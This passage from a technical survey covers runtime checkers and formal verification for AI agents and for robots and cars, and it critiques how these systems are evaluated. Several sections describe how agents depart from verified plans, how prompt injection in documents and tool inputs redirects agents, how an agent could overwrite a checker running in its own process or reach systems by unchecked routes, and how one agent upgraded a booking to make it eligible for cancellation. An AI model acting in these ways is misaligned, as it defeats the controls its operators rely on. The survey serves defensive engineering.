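He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, built a system that does this for language-model agents. The model writes its plan as a guarded transition system, a graph in which each node is a stage of the procedure and each edge can call one tool. A guard is a condition that decides which edge the agent may take. The paper's example is a faulty plan for cancelling a reservation, simplified here to a single ground for cancelling:

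```
LOOKUP        look up the reservation         -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE     hrs = hours since booking       -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES   if hrs <= 24                    -> DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                       -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL     cancel the reservation          -> DONE
```

The plan never checks whether the passenger has already flown. To find such mistakes, SOTERIA translates the plan into conditions for Dafny, an automatic program verifier. At each stage s, it uses the postconditions of the tools called so far to build a formula Σ(s) that describes all the values the plan's variables could have at that point. Dafny then tries to prove three properties.

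Every call must satisfy the precondition in the tool's contract. If the plan calls tool a with arguments v under guard g, Dafny has to prove Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ(v), where Pₐ is the tool's precondition. The implication must hold for every possible result of the earlier calls.

**Progress** means that the plan never gets stuck. Each stage must be reachable, and at least one guard must be true whenever the agent reaches it. In the example, the guards "hrs ≤ 24" and "otherwise" cover every case. If the model had written "hrs < 24" and "hrs > 24", the agent would get stuck at exactly 24 hours.

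**Policy compliance.** Every path through the plan must satisfy the rules. Dafny keeps an imaginary log of the calls on each path, with their order, arguments and results. The rule about flown flights is:

∀ c: Cancel. ∃ c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

The rule requires that before every cancellation, a call to the No-Flown tool for the same reservation has confirmed that no flight has been flown. On the path to DONE, the log contains a cancellation but no such call, so the proof fails. SOTERIA reports the broken rule to the model, which can add the missing check before any tool runs.

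The log also records where values come from, so a rule can require the agent to take a refund amount from the reservation record. This would catch an invented amount.

To keep plans short, the system provides a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling and refunding. The model can call a sub-plan like a tool, and Dafny relies on the sub-plan's contract without checking its contents again. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the retry limit when the model could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it could not.

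The proof assumes that the tools behave as their contracts describe. It also covers only plans without loops, and Dafny may fail to finish a proof that is possible in principle. If no plan passes after eight retries, SOTERIA continues with the best partly verified one. In the normal mode, even a fully verified plan is only guidance, because the language model that carries it out may call any tool.

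SOTERIA therefore adds a second checker that runs just before each call. It appends the proposed call to the record of actual calls and tests the result against the rules. If the agent tries to cancel without the flown-status check, the checker blocks the call and reports the missing step. The agent can then call No-Flown and try again. Testing a concrete record is much easier than proving a property of every path, so the runtime checker needs no solver and adds little delay.

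A stricter mode permits only the calls in a fully verified plan, which makes it less flexible. If the customer also asks about another reservation, for example, it blocks the lookup even though the lookup is harmless.

### How much the plan check contributed

He et al. tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks: 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a collection of long tasks involving files and other software. They tested it with four models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, they also ran each model with no checker, with NeMo Guardrails, which uses a language model to judge each action, and with AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which check rules at run time.

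The results for Opus 4.6 show both the largest gains and the largest loss. All figures are percentages of tasks:

| Test set | Completed, no checker | Completed with no violation, no checker | Best of the three other checkers, no violation | SOTERIA, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| Retail | 53.5 | 46.5 | 38.6 | 90.4 |
| Toolathlon | 30.2 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 18.6 |

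On Toolathlon, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks without a checker and 8 with SOTERIA, but only 5 of those 13 were completed without a violation. Whether SOTERIA improved the result depends on how much the rules matter. Many of the Toolathlon rules are procedural, such as listing a directory before writing a file and reading the file back afterwards, so an agent can write a good file and still commit a violation by not listing the directory first. Haiku also completed fewer Toolathlon tasks with SOTERIA (9.3%) than without it (16.3%). In the other ten combinations of model and test set, completion rose or stayed the same.

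The researchers then added the parts of the system one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success rate | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan, not verified | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With each action also checked | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

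Verifying the plan prevented few violations. With sub-plans, nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification, yet the agent still broke rules 12 times, probably because it departed from its plans. Checking each action removed the remaining violations. A plan checker is therefore likely to offer little protection unless something also forces the agent to follow the plan.

The experiment did not test the runtime checker without a plan, so it doesn't show how much planning helps an agent recover from a blocked call. AgentSpec is the closest comparison because it enforces a translation of the same rules without a plan. In the main test with GPT-5.4-mini, AgentSpec had a safe success rate of 50% on the airline tasks, compared with SOTERIA's 60%. When He and colleagues ran that comparison five times, with SOTERIA limited to three planning retries, AgentSpec averaged 48.0% and SOTERIA 50.8%,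 with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. SOTERIA's advantage in completing tasks is therefore uncertain for this model.

SOTERIA also cost more on airline tasks, at about $0.80 per task with Opus compared with $0.32 without a checker, because it writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, it cost less, at $0.43 per task compared with $0.97.

### What 100% conformance measures

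He and colleagues report that SOTERIA had zero violations and 100% conformance with all four models on all three test sets. These results are weak evidence that the agents followed the airline's policy, because the checker enforced the same rules used to score the agents.

The appendices define a run as conformant if it satisfies every formula in the specification and every tool call meets its precondition. The runtime checker blocks calls that would violate those formulas or preconditions, and the paper lists a single set of 98 formulas for the whole evaluation. A working checker will therefore score 100% on any rule it can enforce by blocking, even if the rule translates the policy poorly, so the result shows only that the software worked as intended.

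The researchers say they corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. This is sensible engineering, but they do not report testing the revised rules on new tasks.

Some of the published airline formulas are still looser than the policy. The policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The compensation formula accepts either amount in either case, so a family of four on a delayed flight could receive $400 instead of $200. The cancellation formula accepts any insured booking, even if the passenger has simply changed their mind, although the policy requires the insurance to cover the reason for cancelling.

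A third gap is that none of the 24 airline formulas forbids upgrading a reservation to make it eligible for cancellation. In one run described in the paper, an agent without a checker upgraded a reservation to business class for this purpose and then cancelled it. He and colleagues count the upgrade as a violation, but an agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again, confirmed that no flight had been flown and then cancelled would satisfy every formula. The benchmark gave the original run full credit because the final database matched the expected one, so the benchmark's designers may have considered the upgrade legitimate. If so, the disagreement is about what the policy should be, which a proof cannot settle.

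The 100% score also leaves out parts of the policy that don't appear in tool calls. The researchers checked the specification against the policy clause by clause, looking for rules that govern changes to data and that a program can enforce from the record of calls. An agent could therefore give a customer false information about baggage fees without affecting the score.

The completion figures are better evidence because the benchmarks' own evaluators produced them. Opus completed 88.0% of the airline tasks with SOTERIA and 64.0% without a checker, and the gain on retail tasks was larger. Much of the retail gain came from getting Opus to act, because the plan told it which change to make and when. Without a plan, Opus often collected all the necessary information and then transferred the customer to a human, and it made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one.

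### Checking a translation of the plan

SOTERIA verifies the same plan that it gives to the agent. Ramani and colleagues, by contrast, started with plans in ordinary English and had a language model translate them for a model checker. The translation represents each fact as a true-or-false variable and uses a counter to run the actions in order. The goal becomes the formula F(goal), and the model checker searches for a run that never reaches the goal.

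This arrangement is useful for plans that people or existing agents have already written in English. Among GPT-5's translations that the model checker could read, 99.4% of the plans it accepted were valid, although it rejected about 7% of the valid ones. But the language model writes the actions' preconditions and effects as well as the plan, so it can leave out a condition that the plan violates. The model checker would then correctly verify a different plan from the one the agent is about to run. A plan checker is safer if people write and review the action descriptions once and the language model supplies only the sequence of actions.

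### Planning from a catalogue of tools

Shrestha and colleagues plan with a conventional search instead of a language model. A deterministic program converts an agent's catalogue of tools into PDDL, with each tool's required inputs as preconditions and its outputs as effects. A language model turns the user's request into goals, and the search finds the shortest plan.

Since a tool's results aren't available before it runs, the system's planning model records only whether a type of information is available. Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris and Nice on Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. The planner schedules one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. In the planning model, looking up Paris makes "latitude" available for every city. During execution, a language model adds the missing lookups for Nice and Tuesday, and a deterministic checker accepts them only if the rest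 of the plan remains valid.

This design scored higher than an ordinary tool-calling agent in all 15 comparisons across three language models and four benchmarks, by up to 28.9 percentage points. Replacing the search with a language model's plans reduced the scores of two open models by 4.4 to 16.8 points. With the stronger GPT-5 mini, the difference was clear on only one benchmark, so a conventional planner seems to help less as language models improve.

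The abstraction also lets the checker accept incorrect plans. A plan can pass even if the agent uses the coordinates of Paris for the Nice forecast, because both are latitudes and longitudes. The system requires the agent to cite a source for each argument, and a second language model checks the result afterwards. Checking afterwards is good enough for a weather forecast, but it is too late if the agent has already cancelled the wrong order.

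Unlike the LLM-Modulo loop, this system can sometimes establish that a request is impossible. If the search explores every reachable state without finding the goal, it returns "no plan". If it reaches its limit of 2,048 states first, it returns a different result, which means a plan may still exist. Shrestha and colleagues prove that after a "no plan" verdict, no sequence of calls that their runtime checker permits can complete the request. They have not measured how often the search reaches that verdict.

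The verdict applies only to the program's converted version of the catalogue. If a tool returns a booking reference but its description doesn't mention one, the planner can't use that reference as an input to another tool. Similarly, the proof that the passenger without a card can't change flights is correct for the four actions in the model, but a member of staff who knows that the airline also accepts bank transfers could still make the booking.

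## Checking each tool call of a software agent

Checking a plan does not constrain an agent that departs from it, and many agents never write a plan. They choose one call, read the result and then choose the next. A checker for such an agent must evaluate each call just before it runs, using the call itself, the current state of the data and a record of the earlier calls.

### One call from proposal to log entry

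*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker called Agent-C. In the paper's step-by-step example, a customer named Sofia Li asks a shop's agent to return a digital camera. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else, but the agent immediately tries to fetch her order details.

A language model produces only text, so the program that runs the agent extracts the tool's name and arguments from that text and passes them on. The checker intercepts the call before the tool runs and looks up the facts it needs, in this case whether the order exists and who owns it. The tool's developers supply small read-only functions for these lookups.

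Next, the checker evaluates its rule against the call, the facts and the calls so far. In simplified form, the rule is:

```
before get_order_details(order):
  the order exists, and
  an earlier call to find_user_id_by_email returned the order's owner
```

There are no earlier calls, so the checker rejects the proposal and returns an error message. The agent can then ask for Sofia's email address, find her account and propose the call again, and the checker will accept it. When Kamath and colleagues instead used DynaGuard, a language model that judges calls against a written policy, the agent disclosed the order without identifying the customer.

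Finally, the checker logs the tool, its arguments, the facts the checker looked up and the tool's output. Later verdicts depend on this log, so the log is part of the trusted base. If a failed identity lookup were logged as a success, the checker could give a stranger access to the order.

Agent-C assumes that nothing else changes the data between the lookup and the call. If two agents serve the same customer at once, their checkers could both find that an order has not been refunded and both approve a refund. The shop can prevent this by having the database repeat the check and record the refund in one indivisible step.

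### When two permitted calls break a rule

Suppose a shop's agent may refund up to $100 per order without a manager's approval. It refunds $80 because a camera arrived damaged and later refunds another $80 because the same camera arrived late. A checker that tests each call separately accepts both, and the customer receives $160. To block the second refund, the checker has to include the amount already refunded on the order, which it can get from its log or the database. The database is usually better because it also includes refunds made by staff and in earlier conversations.

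A checker that keeps a history can still miss errors if its rules are too loose. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose task is to refund a duplicate charge. If the agent looks up charge C1 and then refunds charge C2, it has not established that C2 is a duplicate, even if both charges are for $49.99. A rule that requires only "a lookup before a refund" would accept this refund. The rule has to require a lookup of the same charge, as Agent-C's rule requires the identified customer to be the owner of the order.

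Agents often act on incomplete evidence of this kind. Lin and colleagues tested ten combinations of a language model and the software that runs it. In 86 cases, the agent only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code was right 97.7% of the time. In 131 other cases, it had to investigate and then take one action itself, and it succeeded in 60.3%. Agents usually carried out a single action correctly once they had gathered the required evidence, but they often failed before that point by acting too soon or stopping their investigation. A checker can block premature actions, but it cannot make an agent keep investigating.

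### Where the checker has to sit

A checker is useful only if every route to an effect passes through it. An agent with an email tool may also be able to send email from a script or a web browser, so builders should list routes by effect rather than by tool name. In 2026, agents at more than one AI developer reached real outside systems over connections that no checker covered.

A sandbox restricts which files and network connections a program can use, but it does not check how the program uses the ones it allows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows outgoing email. An attacker who plants instructions in a document can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message. A builder therefore needs the sandbox to block most access and the checker to examine the calls that the sandbox allows.

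The agent must also be unable to change the checker, its rules or its log. If the checker runs in the same process as a tool that executes code, the agent could write a program that overwrites the checker. Running the checker on a separate machine or under a separate account that the agent can't access prevents this.

Credentials belong outside the agent too. If the gateway holds the database password and adds it only to approved calls, an agent that finds another route to the database still cannot log in. AWS has announced a related service, IAM for Agents. According to inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, it gives an agent its own cryptographically verifiable identity instead of an employee's permissions. The company can then give the agent fewer rights than the employee has.

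Developers can test the checker's placement by switching it off in a test environment and having the agent try all its tools. Every call should fail, and any that succeeds shows that the agent can bypass the checker.

### AgentSpec's triggers and conditions

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to test and the response if they all hold. This one asks for a person's approval before the agent sends money outside the family:

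```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check   !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The conditions are Python functions that receive the user's request and the agent's steps so far. The language has no notation for the order of calls, so a programmer has to write any test of the history by hand. Besides asking a person, a rule can stop the agent, run a fixed action or prompt the language model to reconsider. Reconsidering leaves the decision to the model, so it offers no protection unless the checker also tests the new proposal.

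Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec into LangChain, a common framework for agents, and tested it on a programming agent with 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 of the 750 cases, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions. Leaving out two categories in which the agent's programs turned out not to contain the intended fault gives 333 of 364, or 91%, which is consistent with their figure. Of the remaining categories, the rules missed the most programs in side-channel vulnerabilities, flagging only 3 of 25.

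The researchers then inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless, and allowed them. Every instruction in this test was risky, so the results do not show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

A test with a simulated household robot also included safe tasks. Without AgentSpec, the robot completed hazardous tasks, such as throwing fragile objects, up to 79% of the time in a category. With it, the robot completed none in any of the ten categories, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule about pouring liquids covered 96 dangerous scenarios. The researchers wrote their rules from the benchmarks' risk descriptions, so these results show how well the rules cover known hazards but provide little evidence about hazards that nobody listed.

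Testing the conditions took about 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole run of the agent. When a rule requires approval, the delay depends on how quickly a person responds.

OpenAI's o1 model also wrote some rules for the household robot. One of them prevented harmful pouring by banning all pouring, including watering plants. The paper reports 95.56% both as the precision of these rules and as the share of risky cases they stopped. The second description conflicts with the paper's reported recall of 70.96%, because recall is the share of risky cases that the rules catch.

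### Agent-C and the order of calls

Agent-C's language can directly express the order of tool calls. Its "before" rules require an earlier call, as in Sofia's case, and its "after" rules require a later one. For example, an "after" rule can require an agent to close every file it opens.

An "after" rule poses a problem for a checker. Just after the agent opens a file, the record does not satisfy the rule, but the agent has done nothing wrong yet. Agent-C therefore tests whether the record could still become compliant. It adds the proposed call to the record τ to get τ′, translates τ′ and the rules Ψ into logical formulas, and accepts the call if a solver finds that

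τ′ ∧ Ψ

is satisfiable, meaning that at least one way of continuing the record satisfies every rule. Opening the file passes this test because the agent could close it later. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, no compliant continuation remains, and Agent-C ends the session in an error state.

Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant record stays compliant after Agent-C accepts a call. Agent-C accepts a call only when the solver returns "satisfiable", so it blocks the call if the solver reaches its two-minute time limit.

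Agent-C checks each call while the model is generating it. With an open model, it can discard a rejected call back to the start of the tool's name and have the model continue differently from there. Companies that sell access to closed models do not provide the necessary probabilities, so Agent-C has to prompt those models again from the beginning. With an 8-billion-parameter open model, re-prompting this way lowered the safe success rate on shop tasks from 42.1% to 36.5% and used more tokens.

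The main tests used 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-Bench. All figures are percentages of tasks:

| Model and tasks | No violation, no checker | Safe success rate, no checker | Safe success rate, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
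| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

There were no violations with Agent-C, but as with SOTERIA, the plan checker in the previous section, this mainly confirms that the software enforces its own rules. Safe success rates rose modestly for these models and much more for weaker ones. A 32-billion-parameter open model went from 25.5% to 53.3% on the shop tasks, but on the airline tasks it did slightly better with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%).

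Kamath and colleagues also wrote 34 tasks in which a simulated customer pursues a forbidden goal. Without a checker, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the shop cases. With Agent-C, no model did so in any of the cases. However, according to the paper's table of metrics, harm counts only if the agent also violated the policy, so an agent with no violations has zero harm by definition.

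Such a score can miss gaps between a policy and the formula that encodes it, as one of the published rules shows. The shop's policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a checker tried to refund a credit-card purchase to PayPal because the customer insisted. Adding Agent-C prevented this. But the formula accepts any payment identifier that contains "gift_card", so a customer could direct the refund to someone else's gift card unless the refund tool checks who owns it.

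With the 32-billion-parameter model, tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no checker. These times cover the whole conversation, including the checking and any extra text the model generated.

### VeriGuard's verified policy function

A programmer who writes rules in Python could make a mistake. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) is designed to remove this risk before the agent starts work. A language model turns a request such as "the agent must not email people outside the company" into a Python function that accepts or rejects an action, and writes preconditions and postconditions for the function. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or chooses the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then runs automatically generated tests and uses Nagini, a verifier for Python, to prove that the function meets its conditions.

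At run time, the verified function needs arguments, such as a list of recipients. In the experiments, a second call to a language model extracted these from the agent's text, which puts an unverified component between the agent and the verified function. In an example from the extraction prompt used by Miculicich and colleagues, the text gives one recipient's email address and only the name of another, yet the extracted list contains an address for both. A proof about the function does not protect against an invented address in its input. Tool calls already contain structured arguments, so builders can avoid the problem by passing those arguments directly to the function.

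The researchers tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents by planting instructions in their inputs, tools and memory. Without a defence, between 50% and 64% of the attacks succeeded on average, depending on the model. With VeriGuard, none did. The effect on the agents' own tasks varied (all figures are percentages of tasks completed):

| Model | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, language model as judge | Attack, VeriGuard |
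|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7 | 42.1 | 40.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1 | 43.1 | 44.6 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8 | 89.0 | 68.3 | 85.1 |

VeriGuard and the judge both stopped every attack, but the agent completed more tasks with VeriGuard. In a test that added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before formal verification was added. The benchmark was therefore too easy to show whether formal verification adds any protection.

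In two access-control tests, the task was to decide whether an agent should allow or deny a request. VeriGuard made no errors on the hospital records test. On the web tasks test, it caught 99% to 100% of the forbidden actions, but 5% to 9% of its rejections were wrong. The extraction step calls a language model for every check, so VeriGuard is likely to add far more delay than AgentSpec's few milliseconds.

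### CaMeL and the origin of each argument

An airline agent might look up a booking and then email the passenger's hotel. Sending the arrival time is harmless, but sending the passenger's passport number leaks personal data. The agent calls the same two tools in the same order in both cases, so a rule about the order of calls cannot distinguish them. One AgentSpec rule has a similar limitation because it flags any program that both fetches an untrusted web page and writes output. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracking the data through the program would be more accurate.

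CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks the data that an agent passes to its tools. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which combines CaMeL with temporal logic, one language model takes the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. Another extracts values from untrusted material, such as incoming emails. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy allows or denies the call based on the tool, the arguments and their labels.

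In the airline example, the label on the passport number would list the passenger and the airline as permitted readers, so the policy would block an email sending the passport number to the hotel. The label on the arrival time could also list the hotel, so the policy would allow an email to the hotel containing only the arrival time.

This arrangement also limits prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads. Planted text reaches only the second model, which has no tools and cannot send instructions to the first, so the attacker can't add a step to the plan. The attacker might still alter a value, for example by making the second model extract a different recipient's address. The label shows that the address came from an untrusted email, so the policy can reject it.

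A label records where a value came from but not whether it is true. If planted text changes the arrival time, the hotel may receive a wrong time that came from a permitted source. Someone also has to decide which sources to trust and who may read each kind of data.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with comparable performance on the agents' tasks. Comparing labels needs no language model, though extracting values from untrusted text does. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises writing the plans in Python because features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow.

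### ProbGuard's early warnings

Some violations build up gradually. For example, a household robot may have to return to the kitchen within ten minutes whenever the stove is on. Each step away from the kitchen is allowed until the time runs out, and by then the robot may be too far away to get back.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) estimates the probability of such a violation in advance. The system describes each moment by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on, and counts how often each combination of facts leads to another in recorded runs. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 recorded steps and turned the stove on in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of that transition is 16.85%. The system also adds a small amount to the count of every physically possible transition, so that those missing from the recorded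 runs do not get a probability of zero.

These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. During a run, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe given its current state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a chosen threshold.

Passing this test doesn't prove that an individual action is safe. With a threshold of 90%, ProbGuard may allow a state from which the model predicts a violation in one run out of ten. The prediction may also be wrong, especially if the agent has changed since the recordings were made, for instance because its developers replaced the language model. ProbGuard can warn of danger earlier than a fixed rule, but it doesn't replace a checker that blocks forbidden actions.

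In tests with a household robot, prompting the agent again after a warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.4%, and the agent still completed 80.4% of the tasks it completed without monitoring. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. In simulated driving, the system in the best case warned of a violation 15.8 seconds ahead, at a threshold that caused no false alarms. It added less than 50 milliseconds of delay for the robot and about 100 milliseconds for the car.

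Dantas and colleagues cite a 65.37% reduction in a household study as evidence for runtime monitoring in general. The identical figure suggests that this is the ProbGuard result. If so, it measures a predictor's performance and gives little evidence of how well a deterministic checker would perform.

### AWS Greenlight

Greenlight, which AWS released as a preview in December 2026, combines automatic rule drafting with a checker outside the agent. Help Net Security reports that Greenlight denies access to all tools and network destinations by default, and the customer decides which connections to allow. This helps with complete coverage because any connection the customer forgets about stays blocked.

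A language model drafts the rules from materials the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. An automatic analysis then checks for conflicting rules and for paths to resources the agent should not reach. Before accepting a change, the customer can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. Greenlight installs the approved rules in AWS's gateway for agents or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. The agent cannot see or modify the rules there, according to UA.News' *Amazon's AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents*, which relays a report by Fortune.

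Customers can try these functions in the preview, but AWS's claims about the result are harder to test. A language model first drafts the rules in a formal language, and it can misread a procedure, as AWS's own experiments with translated policies show. Garman's claim, quoted by ITWeb, that the mathematical logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" can therefore be true only once the rules exist in that language.

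Greenlight also infers rules from agents' earlier behaviour, which ITWeb presents as a way to capture practices that nobody wrote down. But the logs may also contain mistakes. If an agent has been sending refunds to the wrong accounts for months, the language model could draft a rule that permits this, and a reviewer would have to catch the mistake.

TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026) quotes AWS as saying that Greenlight's accuracy means people can trust agents with high-stakes tasks. Neither Help Net Security nor ITWeb gives test results to support this, such as the number of violations prevented, the effect on completed tasks or the delay per call. They also do not explain how the service takes earlier calls into account. A customer could test this in the preview by setting a refund limit of $100 per order and having an agent request two $80 refunds for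 the same order.

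## Checking the movements of a vehicle or robot

A checker can compare a proposed refund with a fixed limit, but the limit for a moving car depends on its speed, the strength of its brakes and the time until the next check.

Suppose a car that can brake at up to 5 m/s² is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 41 metres away, and the planner proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. A checker that tests only the next state will accept this, because the car will still be 39 metres from the obstacle. But the car will then be travelling at 20.2 m/s and need 40.8 metres to stop, so even with full braking it will hit the obstacle at about 4 m/s.

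After the proposed action, the car must therefore still have a safe way out, which here is to brake in a straight line.

### The braking rule

Let v be the car's speed, A its maximum acceleration, b its braking deceleration and e the interval between checks. In the worst case, the planner accelerates the car at A for the whole interval, and the fallback then has to stop it.

1. During the interval, the car covers ev + Ae²/2.
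2. At the end of the interval, its speed is v + Ae.
3. Braking from that speed takes another (v + Ae)²/(2b).

Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the condition for accepting the acceleration:

gap ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Ae²/2 + ev)

The first term is the distance the car needs if it brakes immediately. The second is the extra distance it needs because the checker cannot intervene for e seconds.

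With v = 20 m/s, A = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s², the first term is 40 metres. The car needs 40 + 1.4 × 2.01 = 42.8 metres if the checker runs every 0.1 seconds, and 40 + 1.4 × 10.25 = 54.4 metres if it runs every 0.5 seconds. At a gap of 45 metres, only the faster checker can accept the acceleration, so checking more often reduces false rejections.

The rule works indefinitely because it preserves the invariant gap ≥ v²/(2b), which means that the car still has enough room to stop. If the checker accepts an acceleration, the calculation above shows that the invariant will hold at the next check. If it rejects the proposal, the car brakes, and each metre it travels reduces both the gap and the remaining stopping distance by one metre, so the invariant still holds. The car can therefore always stop in time if it had enough room at the start, whatever the planner proposes.

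Quesel's *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* uses integration to derive the stopping distance v²/(2b) for a car that approaches a stop sign at speed v and brakes with deceleration b. KeYmaera is a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine a computer's separate decisions with continuous motion. Proving that a repeating cycle of decisions and motion is safe requires an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, remains true after each cycle and implies the safety requirement. The paper's first stop-sign model assumes that the controller reacts at the exact moment the car reaches its last safe braking point. Such models are often easier to prove, but a real controller checks at intervals, for example every 50 milliseconds, so the safe distance must also allow for the car's motion between checks.

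The proof applies only if the values it assumes hold for the real car. If a wet road reduces the braking to 3 m/s², a car that accelerated 42.8 metres from the obstacle will hit it at about 13 m/s. A designer who allows for wet roads has to require a gap of 70 metres, and the checker will then reject many safe accelerations on dry roads. Sensor errors require a similar margin. If the obstacle is another moving car, the rule also needs an assumption about how hard that car might brake.

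### Simplex with a proved safe region

Most machines have no formula as simple as the braking rule, so in the Simplex architecture engineers calculate in advance a region of states from which the fallback can always recover. At each interval, the checker uses a model to predict the state that the proposed command would lead to. If that state lies inside the region, the checker accepts the command. Otherwise the fallback takes over while the machine is still inside the region.

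Engineers can find such a region with a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that behaves like energy. If V always falls while the fallback is in control, the machine cannot leave the set of states where V is below some value c. Engineers then choose c so that every state in the set is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) explains that a standard optimisation can produce both the fallback and the checker if the machine's equations and limits are linear. There is no equally direct method for nonlinear machines. The proved region is also usually smaller than the true one, so the checker intervenes earlier than necessary.

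In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarged the region for a delivery robot that has to stay within one metre of its path. They first proved that the fallback always settles inside a small ellipse of position and heading errors. They then divided the surrounding states into cells and calculated every movement the robot could make from each cell under the fallback. They added a cell to the region if all these movements stayed within one metre of the path and ended inside the ellipse. If a cell failed, they split it and tested the parts.

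The researchers repeated this for different path curvatures. While the robot drives, the checker estimates the curvature ahead and uses the region for that curvature, which is larger than a single region valid for every bend. The advance calculation took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback. In 81,749 checks on the real robot, the checker took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond interval.

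The tests show how much a proof depends on its model. In 4,000 runs of a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, Jäger and colleagues reversed the planner's steering for three seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. With the same one-interval prediction, the real robot strayed by up to 11.4 metres, because the equations left out effects such as wheel slip and slow motors.

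The researchers responded by predicting further ahead. When they predicted 15 intervals (0.75 seconds) ahead, the robot stayed within 0.69 metres in every test. With ten intervals, it broke the one-metre limit three times when the checker could switch between two fallbacks. They then used a 12-interval prediction to guard a neural network that had learned to drive the robot by imitating a person. In three runs on an urban track, the largest error was 0.41 metres. The fallback took over three times, for about a second at most, not counting interventions at the start and end of the track.

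This result is promising for a learned controller, but it comes from only three runs, and 12 intervals lies between a setting that failed and one that passed. Because Jäger and colleagues chose the prediction length by trial, the evidence that the real robot is safe comes more from these tests than from the proof. They suggest adding wheel slip and motor delays to the advance calculation, which would replace the trial and error.

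A learned controller can also fail by responding too late. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) note that graphics processors make neural networks faster on average but make their delays less predictable. They divided one chip into two isolated parts. One runs the neural network under Linux, and the other contains the checker, the fallback and the connections to sensors and motors, so the fallback can still act if the network crashes or misses a deadline.

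Nesti and colleagues tried this design on a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright and on a small rover. For the pendulum, they used a Lyapunov function to calculate a region. For the rover, they set limits on quantities such as its speed and distance from obstacles, because it is hard to write equations that cover every dangerous situation for such a machine. They warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable, which is one reason returning control to the planner needs its own rules.

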